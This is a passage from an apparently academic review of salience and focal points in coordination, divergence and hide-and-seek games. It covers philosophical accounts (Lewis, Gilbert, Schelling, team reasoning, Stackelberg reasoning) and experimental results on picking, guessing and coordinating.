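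Gilbert is less comfortable with Lewis's suggestion that the tendency need not be real. If it is not, the players each wrongly believe that they alone are reasoning while the others follow an impulse. She finds it more plausible that each person feels drawn to red, knows that others do too, and sees no reason to resist.

Either way, the answer assumes a fact about human psychology, or at least a common belief about it. Cognitive hierarchy theory makes the same kind of assumption about what level 0 players do. It can explain how a small shared inclination leads to widespread agreement, but it has to take the inclination as given.

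Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, argues that Lewis's account has a further problem. Two friends who have always met for lunch at McDonald's must choose between McDonald's and Wendy's without communicating. One of them can use their past lunches to predict where the other will go. But if she thinks he is predicting her choice in the same way, Schönherr argues, her prediction should depend only on what he expects, because he wants to meet her and will go where he expects to find her. The past lunches are then no longer direct evidence of what he will do, just as a chair's red appearance is no longer evidence that it is red once we learn that a red light is shining on it.

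On this view, expectations about expectations undermine the original prediction, whereas Lewis thought they reinforced it. Schönherr concludes that a player can use salience to predict her partner only while she suspends judgement about what her partner expects. A level 1 player nearly meets this condition, since she treats her partner as not thinking about her at all. The objection is more serious for Lewis's fully rational players, who are supposed to know that they reason alike.

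### Team reasoning as an answer

A team reasoner does not need to predict what her partner will do, so Gilbert's regress does not start. If Sally asks what she and Joe should do, she can conclude that they should both use the clue from the radio, because they have no better clue and would otherwise have a one in four chance of surviving.

Gilbert rejects a similar proposal from Schelling. She agrees that people would solve more coordination problems if they all chose the uniquely salient option. But one player's decision to follow that rule does not make the other follow it, so each has a reason to follow it only if they expect the other to. In team reasoning, a rational person may start by asking what "we" should do. This assumes that the players can see themselves as a unit and that each will act on the answer. Gilbert's definition of rationality rules out this starting point, since each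 agent asks what to do given the other's likely choice.

Schelling defended his view on practical grounds. Without some shared rule, players can succeed only by luck, so he considered the best rule they could find to be rational, however odd its justification. Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006) argue in *Finding the key* that his view is a sound theory of rational coordination, although it is not the deductive system that classical game theory requires.

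Sugden identifies several claims in Schelling's defence: choosing focal points already works for an individual, given how other people behave; it works better as more people do it; and everyone is better off if all do it than if nobody does. The first claim relies on the same human tendency that Lewis used. The practical defence is therefore good advice for people dealing with other people, but it would not persuade Gilbert's Sally, who knows nothing about what people tend to do.

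### Colman's Stackelberg reasoning

Some theorists have tried to answer the objection by redescribing the game. In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier considered two people who must meet at one of two London stations, where trains from Leicester arrive at the same time. One railway is busier, which makes its station salient. Gauthier replaced the choice between stations with a choice between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience by choosing at random. If a meeting is worth 5 to each person, each can expect 5 if both seek salience and 2.5 if either ignores it, so seeking is now the obvious choice.

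Gilbert replies that this only moves the problem, because each traveller has a reason to see the choice in this way only if the other does too. The new description also leaves out the option of deliberately going to the quieter station, which would be the right choice if the other traveller were going there.

Colman (1997), in *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games*, also argues that such games, suitably modelled, reduce to games with one outcome that is best for everyone. To explain why players choose that outcome, he proposes the Stackelberg heuristic, named after an economic model in which one firm moves first and another responds. Each player imagines that her partner will foresee her choice and give the best reply to it, and she chooses the option that would then turn out best. Footballer A reasons that B will go whichever way he does. They would have a 10 per cent chance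 of scoring if they both went left and an 11 per cent chance if they both went right, so he goes right.

The heuristic cannot help Sally and Joe until they redescribe their choice. If Sally imagines that Joe will foresee whichever button she presses, any of the four colours would free them. She and Joe both need to adopt the same description, one in which using the clue from the radio is better than ignoring it.

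Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, consider a later version of Stackelberg reasoning alongside cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning. They note that orthodox game theory gives players no reason to do their part even when one outcome is best for all of them. In Stackelberg reasoning, players have a reason because each assumes that the other will anticipate their choice, although neither can see what the other does.

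Colman calls his justification conditional. One defense of its central assumption uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what it indicates as well as what it causes. If Sally believes that she and Joe think alike, her decision to press red may be evidence that he will press red too, even though it does not cause him to. The more she suspects that Joe reasons differently, the weaker that evidence becomes.

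## Experiments that pay people to give the same answer

For most of his questions, Schelling had no comparison group of people who picked an answer without trying to match anyone. Mehta and colleagues included such a group in their experiments, which Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, credits as the first controlled tests of whether people use focal points in pure coordination games.

### Agreeing on a car, a mountain and a year

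The first part of the experiments used open questions like Schelling's, such as "name a car manufacturer", "name a mountain" and "name a year". Some people tried to match a partner, while others just had to give an answer. According to Janssen, the agreement rate among people trying to match was 0.80 for the car manufacturer, 0.79 for the mountain and 0.51 for the year.

These rates almost determine p, the share of people who gave the most common answer. Each rate is above 0.5, which is possible only if p is also above 0.5. The rate is close to p² if the other people's answers are widely scattered, and it is p² + (1 − p)² if they all give the same second answer. A rate of 0.80 therefore means that about 89 per cent of people named the same manufacturer. A rate of 0.51 means that between 57 and 71 per cent named the same year, although they had thousands of years to choose from.

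People who were only picking agreed much less often. Janssen infers that coordinators follow secondary or Schelling salience, not primary salience. This seems right for the coordinators as a group, since primary salience alone would have left their answers as scattered as the pickers', but some coordinators may have written down the first manufacturer they thought of.

Explaining such results by salience can also be circular. If the only evidence that an answer was salient is that people chose it, its salience cannot explain their choice. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden raised this worry, and in a companion paper of 1994 they stated some rules in advance and tested them with ten "assignment games". In these games, each player assigns a set of objects and wins by making the same assignment as a partner.

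Three proposed rules made predictions for eight of the ten games, and the predicted assignment was the most common one in seven of those eight. Players coordinated almost as well in the other two games, so they evidently had ways of finding a shared answer besides these rules.

The rule that works best can also depend on whether players choose from a list. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an experiment by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden in which people tried to match on a car manufacturer. Ferrari was the most common choice when the options were Ferrari, Ford, Mercedes, BMW and Honda, but Ford was the most common when people could name any manufacturer. Ferrari's racing history may set it apart on the short list, but people answering the open question can also consider other manufacturers that have raced or that stand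 out in some other way.

### A guessing task in Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) added a guessing task to test whether coordinators were predicting pickers' answers or looking for a shared rule. They ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. The table gives the normalised coordination index, on which random choice scores 1.

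| Task | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | 1.116 | 1.204 |
| Guessing | 1.259 | 1.982 |
| Coordinating | 1.819 | 2.197 |

In both cities, pickers agreed only a little more than they would have by choosing at random, and coordinators agreed much more. The rise in agreement from picking to guessing was 78 per cent of the rise from picking to coordinating in Nottingham, but only 20 per cent in Amsterdam. Predicting other people's default answers could therefore explain most of the coordinators' extra agreement in Nottingham but little of it in Amsterdam, where coordinators must have been doing something that guessers were not.

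In one of the two word tasks that Gneezy and Rottenstreich report, Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, all capitals except Mannheim. Among guessers, 17 per cent expected a picker to choose Mannheim, slightly less than the 20 per cent expected from random answers. Among coordinators, 44 per cent chose it. Team reasoning easily explains this, because the rule "name the only city that is not a capital" leads both players to the same answer, even though few people would expect a picker to choose Mannheim.

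English participants had a similar list: Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. The same rule would have led them to Calais, but 61 per cent of coordinators and 51 per cent of guessers chose Paris. Here people trying to match mostly gave the answer they would have given if asked to guess a picker's choice, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

The indices could explain the difference between the cities without assuming that the Dutch reason as a team and the English do not. Guessers in Nottingham agreed with each other almost twice as often as random choosers, so a coordinator there could do quite well by naming whatever she thought others would pick. In Amsterdam the same policy would barely have beaten chance. A team reasoner who understood this would choose the popular answer in Nottingham and the odd one out in Amsterdam. Bardsley and colleagues took a view of this kind. They noted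 that a large majority in each city used the same method, and they credited players with an ability to solve coordination problems that neither theory fully captures.

The indices don't explain why agreement among guessers differed so much between Nottingham and Amsterdam when Nottingham's pickers agreed only slightly more than Amsterdam's. Nottingham's guessers may all have detected a small lead for Paris, or they may have shared a belief about pickers that was partly wrong. Either would make the guessers agree more, even if the pickers agreed little.

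Bardsley and colleagues looked for an explanation in a follow-up questionnaire that asked people about their "favourite" option and the one that "stands out". A student may like Paris best and still see that Calais stands out from four capitals. If the setting leads people to think about which option they like, someone trying to coordinate will wonder what others like, and the answer will resemble a guess. The odd one out is an obvious candidate when the setting leads people to think about how the options differ. The same kind of person could therefore behave like an Amsterdam participant in the first setting and a Nottingham participant in the second. Bardsley and colleagues concluded from the questionnaire that the way players reason depends on the context of the decision.

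This is plausible but still a conjecture, because nobody randomly assigned people to think about favourites or about differences before they played. What people say about the options in a questionnaire may not be what they considered while trying to match, and asking them which option stands out may itself make them look for one. The two experiments also took place in different countries and used different lists of options, and Paris may be a stronger favourite against its four rivals than any capital on the Dutch list. Any of these differences could have changed the result without changing how people reason.

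### When famous options compete with the odd one out

Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less impressed by the 44 per cent who chose Mannheim. They suggest that more people might have chosen it if the other options had been Nottingham, Newcastle, Hull and Derby, which are as obscure as Mannheim and resemble each other. They therefore ran experiments that varied how famous the options were but always included one that was plainly different in kind.

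Their participants were business students at the University of California, San Diego. In the first experiment, each list had two American presidents and one Chinese city. Separate groups worked on three sets of instructions:

- Pickers chose any option, and then earned $5 if they correctly guessed what another picker had chosen.
- Coordinators earned $5 if they chose the same option as a partner.
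- A third group earned $5 if they and a partner both chose the option that an earlier participant had named as different from the others.

Each student received the options on cards and shuffled them before looking, so nobody could match answers by choosing the first card. The table shows how many people chose the city.

| Options | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating | Looking for the different one |
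|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |

Trying to match drew people towards the city when all three options were obscure, but not when all three were famous. With the famous options, the coordinators agreed about 33 per cent of the time, no better than random choice, even though almost everyone could identify Shanghai as the different one when told to look for it. With Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, the coordinators mostly split between the two presidents and agreed about as rarely.

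Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that prominent options keep players from reasoning as a team about which option is distinct, so players fall back on primary or secondary salience. The results for Shanghai do not entirely fit this conclusion. Shanghai was the most common choice among both pickers and guessers, so a player following either group would have chosen it, but most coordinators chose a president. The fall from 51 per cent of guessers to 38 per cent of coordinators is small enough to be chance, but the coordinators showed no sign of the convergence that either theory would predict if players were confident in their beliefs.

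A second experiment used photographs of one man and three women. Its results include clear examples of the different ways an incentive to match can change answers.

| Photographs | Chose the man: picking | Guessing | Coordinating | Agreement rate: picking | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man, three unknown women | 57% | 71% | 90% | 40% | 82% |
| Unknown man, three unknown women | 19% | 33% | 57% | 31% | 39% |
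| Famous man, three famous women | 8% | 6% | 35% | 29% | 26% |
| Unknown man, three famous women | 10% | 8% | 25% | 28% | 24% |

Pickers already favoured the famous man among unknown women, and the incentive increased his lead. He was both the only celebrity and the only man, so his gain could reflect either kind of reasoning. When all four people were unknown, nearly half of the pickers chose one particular woman, who was also the guessers' favourite, but most coordinators chose the man. The coordinators' choice is hard to explain as an attempt to predict what pickers would choose.

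In the third row, only 8 per cent of pickers chose the comedian Zach Galifianakis over Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Mila Kunis, and 6 per cent of guessers expected anyone to. Among coordinators he was the most common choice, at 35 per cent. Another 27 per cent chose Lawrence, whom 51 per cent of guessers had named. The incentive changed people's answers a lot but didn't help them agree. Some coordinators seem to have looked for the only man and others for the biggest star. Either method might have worked if everyone had used it, but with a mixture of the two, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

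This suggests that players may notice the odd one out and still hesitate to choose it. Janssen describes an example by Michael Bacharach that shows why. Two players must choose the same block from ten, of which two are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which only some people notice. A player who chooses the wavy block is certain to match if her partner has also noticed and chosen it, but she will fail if her partner has seen only the colours. If both players pick a yellow block at random, they match half the time. The wavy block is therefore the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to have noticed the grain.

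Being the only man or the only city is a clue of the same sort, and a player who doubts that her partner will think of using it has some reason not to rely on it. The instructions to look for the different option removed that doubt. The high scores in that task therefore show what coordinators could have achieved with a hint, rather than how many people thought of looking for the different option on their own.

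Coordinators may have chosen Lincoln and Washington for their popularity rather than their fame, since students tended to like both presidents but were neutral about Tianjin. In a pilot study, Gneezy and Rottenstreich used American Airlines, United Airlines and jetBlue, which students typically rated as neutral. Of the students asked to look for the different one, 82 per cent chose jetBlue. Only 20 per cent of coordinators chose it, while 40 per cent chose American and 40 per cent chose United. The effect therefore does not require liking, though liking may still have contributed to the earlier results.

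### When each player prefers a different match

In all these experiments, both players earned the same amount whichever answer they agreed on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels are much less effective at helping players coordinate when the two players' payoffs differ even slightly.

*The Power of Focal Points is Limited* reports an experiment in which some students imagined a game where two players try to meet in Chicago, either at the Sears Tower or at the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each player would receive $100 for meeting at either place. In the other, one player would receive $110 for meeting at the Sears Tower, and the other would receive $110 for meeting at the AT&T Building. The paper's web appendix includes instructions for a similar game played for real money, in which each student was paired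 with an anonymous classmate and both chose the letter X or Y.

In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), 76 per cent of players chose X when every match paid each player $5, which gives an agreement rate of 64 per cent. In the unequal version, matching on X paid $5 to Player 1 and $6 to Player 2, and matching on Y paid the reverse. Only 33 per cent of Player 1s chose X, compared with 61 per cent of Player 2s, so most people in each role chose the letter that would pay them more. The agreement rate fell to 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

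Both players would have earned more if they had always chosen X, which would have paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6. With the choices they actually made, randomly matched players would earn about $2.50 each on average. This is also less than the $3.20 that players could expect when every match paid $5, even though the unequal game offered more money in total for each match.

With two options, the effect of the players' roles is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of Player 1s who choose X and q the share of Player 2s who do. Then

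agreement rate = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

If majorities in both roles favour the same letter, the product is positive and the players match more often than they would by tossing coins, but they match less often if the majorities favour different letters. An incentive to match can therefore reduce agreement when it also gives the two players different reasons for choosing.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that the disagreement reversed when the payoffs were $5 and $5.10, with majorities in each role choosing the letter that would pay them less. Players behaved as though each was giving way to the other, which leads to a mismatch just as both insisting on the larger sum does. We would not expect this if people were simply greedy and ignored the labels. Players seem to have considered how their partner would feel about the payoffs, and X being the more obvious letter was no longer enough to coordinate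 their choices.

Parravano and Poulsen asked whether people would return to the obvious label if more money was at stake. They ran six versions of a similar game with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, 48 in each version. Each student chose once between slips of paper marked A and B. The students took the slips from an envelope and laid them out themselves, so that the position of the slips would not give a cue.

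| Payment for a match | Agreement rate if both players earn the same | Agreement rate if each prefers a different letter |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50, or £0.50 and £0.60 | 75% | 50% |
| £5, or £5 and £6 | 72% | 50% |
| £15, or £15 and £18 | 96% | 50% |

In Parravano and Poulsen's experiment with equal payoffs, 40 of 48 students chose A when matching paid £5, and 47 of 48 did when it paid £15. The question and labels were the same, so the larger reward seems to have changed some people's answers. Raising the reward from 50 pence to £5 made no significant difference, but that comparison is a little less secure because they collected the 50-pence data more than a year after the rest. They also had no picking group, so their results show how agreement changes as an existing incentive grows, but not how many students would have chosen A with no reason to match.

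When payoffs were unequal, higher stakes did not affect how often students matched. Even when they could earn up to £18, they matched only as often as they would have by tossing coins. One equilibrium of the game predicts almost exactly this rate. At stakes of £5 and £6, Player 1 chooses A with probability 5/11 and Player 2 chooses it with probability 6/11, which leaves each indifferent between the letters. They then agree with probability 60/121, or 49.6 per cent. Few students are likely to have calculated this. Parravano and Poulsen point out that players may have stopped noticing the labels, or may have noticed them but doubted that their partners would act on them.

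Labels may matter even when payoffs are not exactly equal, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) consider it too extreme to treat them as mere tie-breakers. But the X and Y results limit what one can infer from a pure coordination game. A high agreement rate on X with equal payoffs does not show that the same people would coordinate if they had even a small conflict of interest.

Unequal payoffs can also distract players from an option that avoids the conflict. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe experiments by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which two players tried to agree on one of three outcomes. The first gave 10 points to Player 1 and 9 to Player 2, the second gave 9 and 10, and the third gave 8 and 7. People rarely chose the third, which is worse for both players than either of the others. But it is also the only one without a mirror image, so a pair that could not tell which of the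 first two to choose could at least agree on it. They would then get 8 and 7 points for certain, whereas each would expect 4.75 if both chose at random between the first two.

The first two options here favour different players, unlike the equal options in the game with three 10s and a 9, and a player may hope that her partner will settle on one of them. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that the higher payoffs distract players from the distinct option the way famous names do.

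### Changes within a person and changes between groups

Most of these experiments gave the picking task and the coordination task to different people. The difference between the groups shows how the incentive changed the distribution of answers, but not how many individuals would have changed theirs.

From the list Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin, 48 per cent of pickers and 64 per cent of coordinators chose Tianjin. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the incentive must have changed at least 16 per cent of people's answers. It could have changed as many as 88 per cent, if most of those who would have picked Tianjin switched to a president and everyone who would have picked a president switched to Tianjin. That pattern is unlikely, but the two percentages don't rule it out. Experimenters would have to observe the same person under both incentives to learn whether her answer changed, and her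 first answer might then influence her second.

To check which options were famous, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked students whether each president and city was prominent, and then asked the same students to predict what another student had said. When the questions used a dictionary definition of prominence, students' predictions differed from their own opinions in only 5 per cent of cases for Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, but in 26 per cent for Buchanan, Pierce and Tianjin. When an option is very well known, people's own views and their beliefs about others' views are nearly the same. Experiments meant to distinguish primary from secondary salience would therefore do better to use options about which people expect to disagree.

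In another of their experiments, the same students played seven rounds. In each round, they tried to match a new partner's answer for $1, then saw how the whole session had chosen. In sessions where the options were always Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver, the median success rate rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the last. But the share choosing Driver, the only man, fell from 22 to 13 per cent, because students who had given an uncommon answer switched to whichever answer had been most common in their session.

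In other sessions, students saw a new list in each round, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean, and reached the three actors only at the end. A student who had grasped the rule of choosing the odd one out could have used it every time. The median success rate started at 42 per cent and ended at 34 per cent, about what random choice would give. The share of students choosing the odd option rose to about half in the fifth and sixth rounds, but fell back to 30 per cent when the actors appeared. This is at most weak evidence that students were learning the rule.

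Pairs who stay together may do better. In an experiment by Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui, which Gneezy and Rottenstreich also describe, each player kept the same partner for many rounds and saw which picture the partner had chosen. At first, people mostly chose pictures they liked. Over time, their choices depended less on their own taste, and many pairs developed conventions that worked on new pictures. Different pairs ended up matching on quite different pictures. Individual players moved away from a default answer, partly because they had experience with a particular partner, which players in a one-off game do not have.

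Even if the comparison between picking and coordinating were perfect, a picker's answer would be only indirect evidence of what a non-strategic player would do. A level 0 player is in the game but does not think about her partner, whereas a picker is not in the game. The picker may treat the task as a request for her favourite, or choose something amusing because nothing depends on her answer.

The proxy could fail in a way that affects the whole comparison if merely reading "you and your partner must choose the same one" makes people look at how the options differ, so that they notice the only man first. A player might then choose him at once, without any belief about her partner and without comparing rules. Her answer would differ from a picker's and would count towards the strategic adjustment, even though the incentive changed it by altering her first thought, not by making her reason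 about anyone else's first thought.

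## Experiments that pay people to give different answers

In a divergence task, Carla and her partner both earn money if their answers differ. Similarly, two guests who each bring one dish to a dinner want to bring different dishes.

In a hide-and-seek game, the seeker wins if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins if they choose different places. Being predictable is therefore bad for a hider, but it wouldn't harm Carla, because a partner who could predict her answer would gladly choose another one.

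Members of a group may also want to match each other while avoiding another group. Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, give the example of two Los Angeles gangs, the Bloods, who wear red bandannas, and the Crips, who wear blue. A Crip who wore orange would differ from the Bloods, but other Crips would not recognise him as one of them.

Heath and colleagues use "coordinated divergence" to describe what the gangs do, where members of a group such as the Crips succeed by agreeing with each other. Ballestero and colleagues use the same phrase for Carla's task, in which people succeed by disagreeing with the rest of their group. The shared phrase makes it easy to confuse the results of the two kinds of experiment.

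### Matching one group while avoiding another

Heath and colleagues recruited 136 people online and described a population in which Group A made up 80 per cent and Group B 20 per cent. Each person had one of four goals, and some would earn $1 for each question where they achieved it.

| Condition | People | Goal | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | 29 | As a member of the majority, match another member | 25.8% |
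| Coordinate | 32 | As a member of the majority, match another member and avoid someone in the minority | 25.5% |
| Diverge | 35 | As a member of the minority, match another member and avoid someone in the majority | 15.8% |
| Idiosyncratic | 40 | Avoid the answer of someone in the majority | 82.1% |

Everyone answered eight of Schelling's own questions and five new ones about sports, football teams, presidents, music and cars.

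The success rates are hard to compare directly because Heath and colleagues scored everyone against two other people, even when the instructions mentioned only one. On the coin question, for example, 86 per cent of the Schelling group chose heads. Two people from this group would match 76 per cent of the time, but three would all match only 64 per cent of the time, and Heath and colleagues used the lower figure in their average.

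Some goals are also easier to achieve by chance than others. With six options, someone choosing at random would match two others 3 per cent of the time, match one and avoid another 14 per cent, and avoid two others 69 per cent. The high score in the Idiosyncratic condition therefore mostly reflects how easy the goal was.

One question did have six options, all of them numbers. The answers changed a great deal from one condition to the next.

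| Number | Schelling | Coordinate | Diverge | Idiosyncratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 19% | 9% | 0% |
| 13 | 21% | 19% | 40% | 21% |
| 99 | 3% | 3% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 41% | 44% | 6% | 18% |
| 261 | 0% | 13% | 17% | 44% |
| 555 | 7% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Success | 10% | 25% | 23% | 81% |

The most common answer was 100 among people in the majority, 13 among those who had to match each other while avoiding a match with the majority, and 261 among those who only had to avoid matching the majority. The agreement rate was roughly a quarter in each condition, so it would not have shown that the answers changed.

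Each participant in the Idiosyncratic condition looked for a number that the majority would not choose, and 44 per cent settled on 261, perhaps because it was the least remarkable number on the list. They had no reason to match each other, and 261 was a good choice for differing from the majority. If Heath and colleagues had instead paid them to differ from each other, they would have done worse than people choosing at random, who agree only one time in six.

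The Diverge group needed a rule that would lead its members to the same unpopular answer. Heath and colleagues suggest that it used two rules. One is to choose the second-most salient option, on the expectation that the majority will choose the most salient. George Washington was the majority's favourite president, and the Diverge group's most common choice was Abraham Lincoln. The other rule is to choose the opposite of the majority's answer. In Schelling's election, most of the majority voted for Robinson, who had led the first ballot. Jones was a close second, but 40 per cent of the Diverge group voted for White, who had come last.

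Choosing an opposite leaves room for small mistakes. If a son who wants to look different from his short-haired father grew his hair only slightly longer, the two would look alike whenever the father was late for a haircut, so long hair is safer.

The two rules can also conflict. When the task was to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, the majority favoured the upper left corner. In the Diverge group, 17 per cent chose the opposite corner, at the bottom right, and another 17 per cent chose the square diagonally next to the upper left corner, arguably the second-most salient. They achieved their goal only 7 per cent of the time.

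Sometimes the Diverge group's most common answer was the same as the majority's. Asked for a time to meet in New York, 48 per cent of the Schelling group and 37 per cent of the Diverge group said noon. Noon was still the best answer for someone in the Diverge group, given what the others said, because it gave her about a one in five chance of matching a member of her own group and avoiding a member of the majority. One o'clock and two o'clock, the next most popular times, each gave her less than a one in ten chance.

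People who only had to avoid the majority had no such difficulty. They proposed meeting at 9:01 pm or 11:38 am, or at Zabar's deli, answers that nobody in the other conditions gave. When asked for a time, they succeeded in 99 per cent of cases. The Diverge group struggled because they had to be different in a way that others could anticipate.

Heath and colleagues had no group of pickers, so their results show how answers vary with the incentive but not which answers people would have given by default.

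### The same country names under four incentives

Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, did include pickers. They also measured how prominent each option was before anyone chose, by counting how often its name appears in books published after 2000. This avoids the circularity of calling an answer salient because people chose it.

*Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games* (Li and Camerer, 2023) used a similar approach with images. An algorithm predicted which parts of a picture would attract attention, and players chose locations in the picture. According to a summary by IGIER, Bocconi University's economics research institute, players trying to choose the same location both chose the visually salient one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent in equilibrium.

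In Sontuoso and Bhatia's first study, 91 Americans tried to match a partner on ten lists of three words, either countries or food ingredients. On average, they chose the word that was most frequent in books 45 per cent of the time, the second most frequent 39 per cent and the least frequent 15 per cent. The agreement rate was 57 per cent for countries and 49 per cent for ingredients, both well above the 33 per cent expected by chance. They also favoured the word at the top of the screen, choosing it 55 per cent of the time when it was the most frequent and 45 per cent of the time when it was not.

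The second study is more informative because 160 people saw the same ten lists of countries under different incentives. One list was Spain, Angola and Norway. Pickers just chose a country, while coordinators earned 10 pence for matching another coordinator. Seekers earned 10 pence for matching a hider, and hiders earned 10 pence for avoiding a match.

| Word chosen | Coordinators | Pickers | Seekers | Hiders |
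|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent in books | 46.19% | 48.46% | 43.64% | 36.86% |
| Middle | 48.10% | 38.21% | 34.09% | 32.85% |
| Least frequent | 5.71% | 13.33% | 22.27% | 30.29% |

The four roles differed clearly in how often they chose the least frequent word. Compared with pickers, coordinators chose it less than half as often and hiders more than twice as often. If people had chosen familiar names out of habit, regardless of the incentive, the four columns would have been similar.

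Coordinators chose the most frequent word about as often as pickers did. They chose the rare word less often and the middle word more often. One possible reason is that frequency in books is only a rough guide to what people think of first. In the list Bahamas, Botswana and Tuvalu, Botswana is the most frequent word, but two Americans who want to match might well expect each other to think of the Bahamas. The incentive to match would then have drawn people to the Bahamas, which is the middle word by frequency.

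This result fits poorly with the explanation that Sontuoso and Bhatia favour, which is a form of level-k theory. Level-k theory is closely related to cognitive hierarchy theory, but in it each player responds only to the level immediately below. In Sontuoso and Bhatia's version, every coordinator who reasons strategically names the most frequent word, so its share should have risen above the pickers' 48 per cent. Instead, it fell slightly. The fall was not statistically significant, so it did not contradict their stated hypothesis, which was only that coordinators would choose the word at least as often as pickers. But the clearest evidence that coordinators reasoned about their partners is that they avoided the rare word.

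Hiders chose each kind of word almost equally often, which is the safest policy for them. They slightly preferred familiar names, but this cost them little. Seekers earned only about 2 per cent more than they would have by choosing at random. These are averages over many people, so they do not show that each hider chose at random.

For the third study, Sontuoso and Bhatia returned to matching and changed what players knew about their partners. Half of the 80 participants lived in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The researchers ranked the words on each list by how typical they were of American or British books, and the word ranked highest for one country was always ranked lowest for the other. On a list that included oatmeal, porridge and granola, granola ranked highest for the United States and porridge for the United Kingdom.

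| What players knew about the partner | Chose the word most typical of their own country | Chose the word least typical of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the same country | 50% | 21% |
| Nothing | 42% | 31% |
| Lives in the other country | 31% | 41% |

The question and the reward were the same in every row, so the players must have been responding to what they believed about their partners. This is good evidence of secondary salience, although only 20 players knew that their partner lived abroad. Their most common choice was the word most typical of the partner's country.

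Knowing the partner's country helped compatriots to match. Pairs of Americans agreed 55 per cent of the time when they knew and 47 per cent when they did not, and British pairs agreed 43 and 39 per cent of the time. Knowing did not help pairs from different countries, who agreed 37 per cent of the time when they knew and 38 per cent when they did not. Such a pair can fail to match even when both players take the other's point of view, as when the British player says granola because her partner is American and the American says porridge because her partner is British.

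### Hiding a treasure in one of four boxes

In the 1990s, the psychologist Amos Tversky, the economist Ariel Rubinstein and their colleagues ran hide-and-seek games that theorists have debated ever since. In the best-known version, a hider puts a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one box. A hider who chooses at random loses the treasure only a quarter of the time, whatever the seeker does.

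The hiders did worse than that. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) report in *Fatal Attraction* that 40 per cent of hiders and 45 per cent of seekers chose the third box, making it the most popular in both roles. Seekers could expect to find the treasure 32 per cent of the time.

Rubinstein and Tversky thought that the players were hardly reasoning strategically and had simply avoided the ends of the row. Crawford and Iriberri objected that this does not explain why seekers favoured the third box more than hiders did. When the hidden object was a mine, which the seeker wanted to avoid, hiders favoured that box more than seekers did. A habit of avoiding the ends would not depend on which player wants to match the other's choice.

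They proposed a level-k explanation. Suppose the boxes at the ends stand out because of their position and B because of its label, so that a player choosing by default would tend to take one of those. The third box is then the least salient. In the version that fits best, the end boxes are the most salient, and the players reason as follows:

- Level 1 hiders choose the third box, to avoid seekers who look in the salient ones. Level 1 seekers look in an end box.
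- Level 2 seekers look in the third box, where they expect level 1 hiders to be. Level 2 hiders avoid the ends, so half choose B and half the third box.
- Level 3 seekers expect this and divide their search between the same two boxes. Level 3 hiders avoid the third box.
- Level 4 players in both roles avoid the third box.

Crawford and Iriberri estimated that 19 per cent of players were at level 1, 32 per cent at level 2, 24 per cent at level 3 and 25 per cent at level 4. These shares imply that 35 per cent of hiders (19 + 16) and 44 per cent of seekers (32 + 12) choose the third box. The actual figures, pooled over six versions of the game, were 37 and 46 per cent.

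No player in this model chooses by default. Players only imagine a level-0 player who does, but their beliefs about that player determine where everyone hides and looks. Default salience could therefore affect people's answers even if all of them were trying to avoid its influence.

The explanation holds only if people choose the third box least by default. Wolff tested this in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k* by asking 405 students at the University of Konstanz simply to click on one of the four boxes. The table compares their choices with those of hiders and seekers in a separate experiment by Heinrich and Wolff.

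| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickers | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Hiders | 15% | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| Seekers | 9% | 22% | 51% | 18% |

Pickers chose the third box almost as often as B and neglected the last box instead. Wolff tried nine measures of salience, including ratings of how conspicuous each box was and guesses about what pickers had done, and none produced the pattern that Crawford and Iriberri's model requires. With the measured patterns instead, the model fitted the original data only slightly better than the assumption that everyone chooses at random.

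The choices of Wolff's pickers suggest a simpler explanation of the hiders' choices. The two middle boxes received 73 per cent of the pickers' clicks and 59 per cent of the hidden treasures, where an even spread would give 50 per cent. The incentive to hide seems to have removed more than half, but not all, of the preference for the middle. The exact share is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments. This explanation also doesn't account for the seekers, half of whom looked in the third box although pickers slightly preferred B.

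### Whether one default carries over to every game

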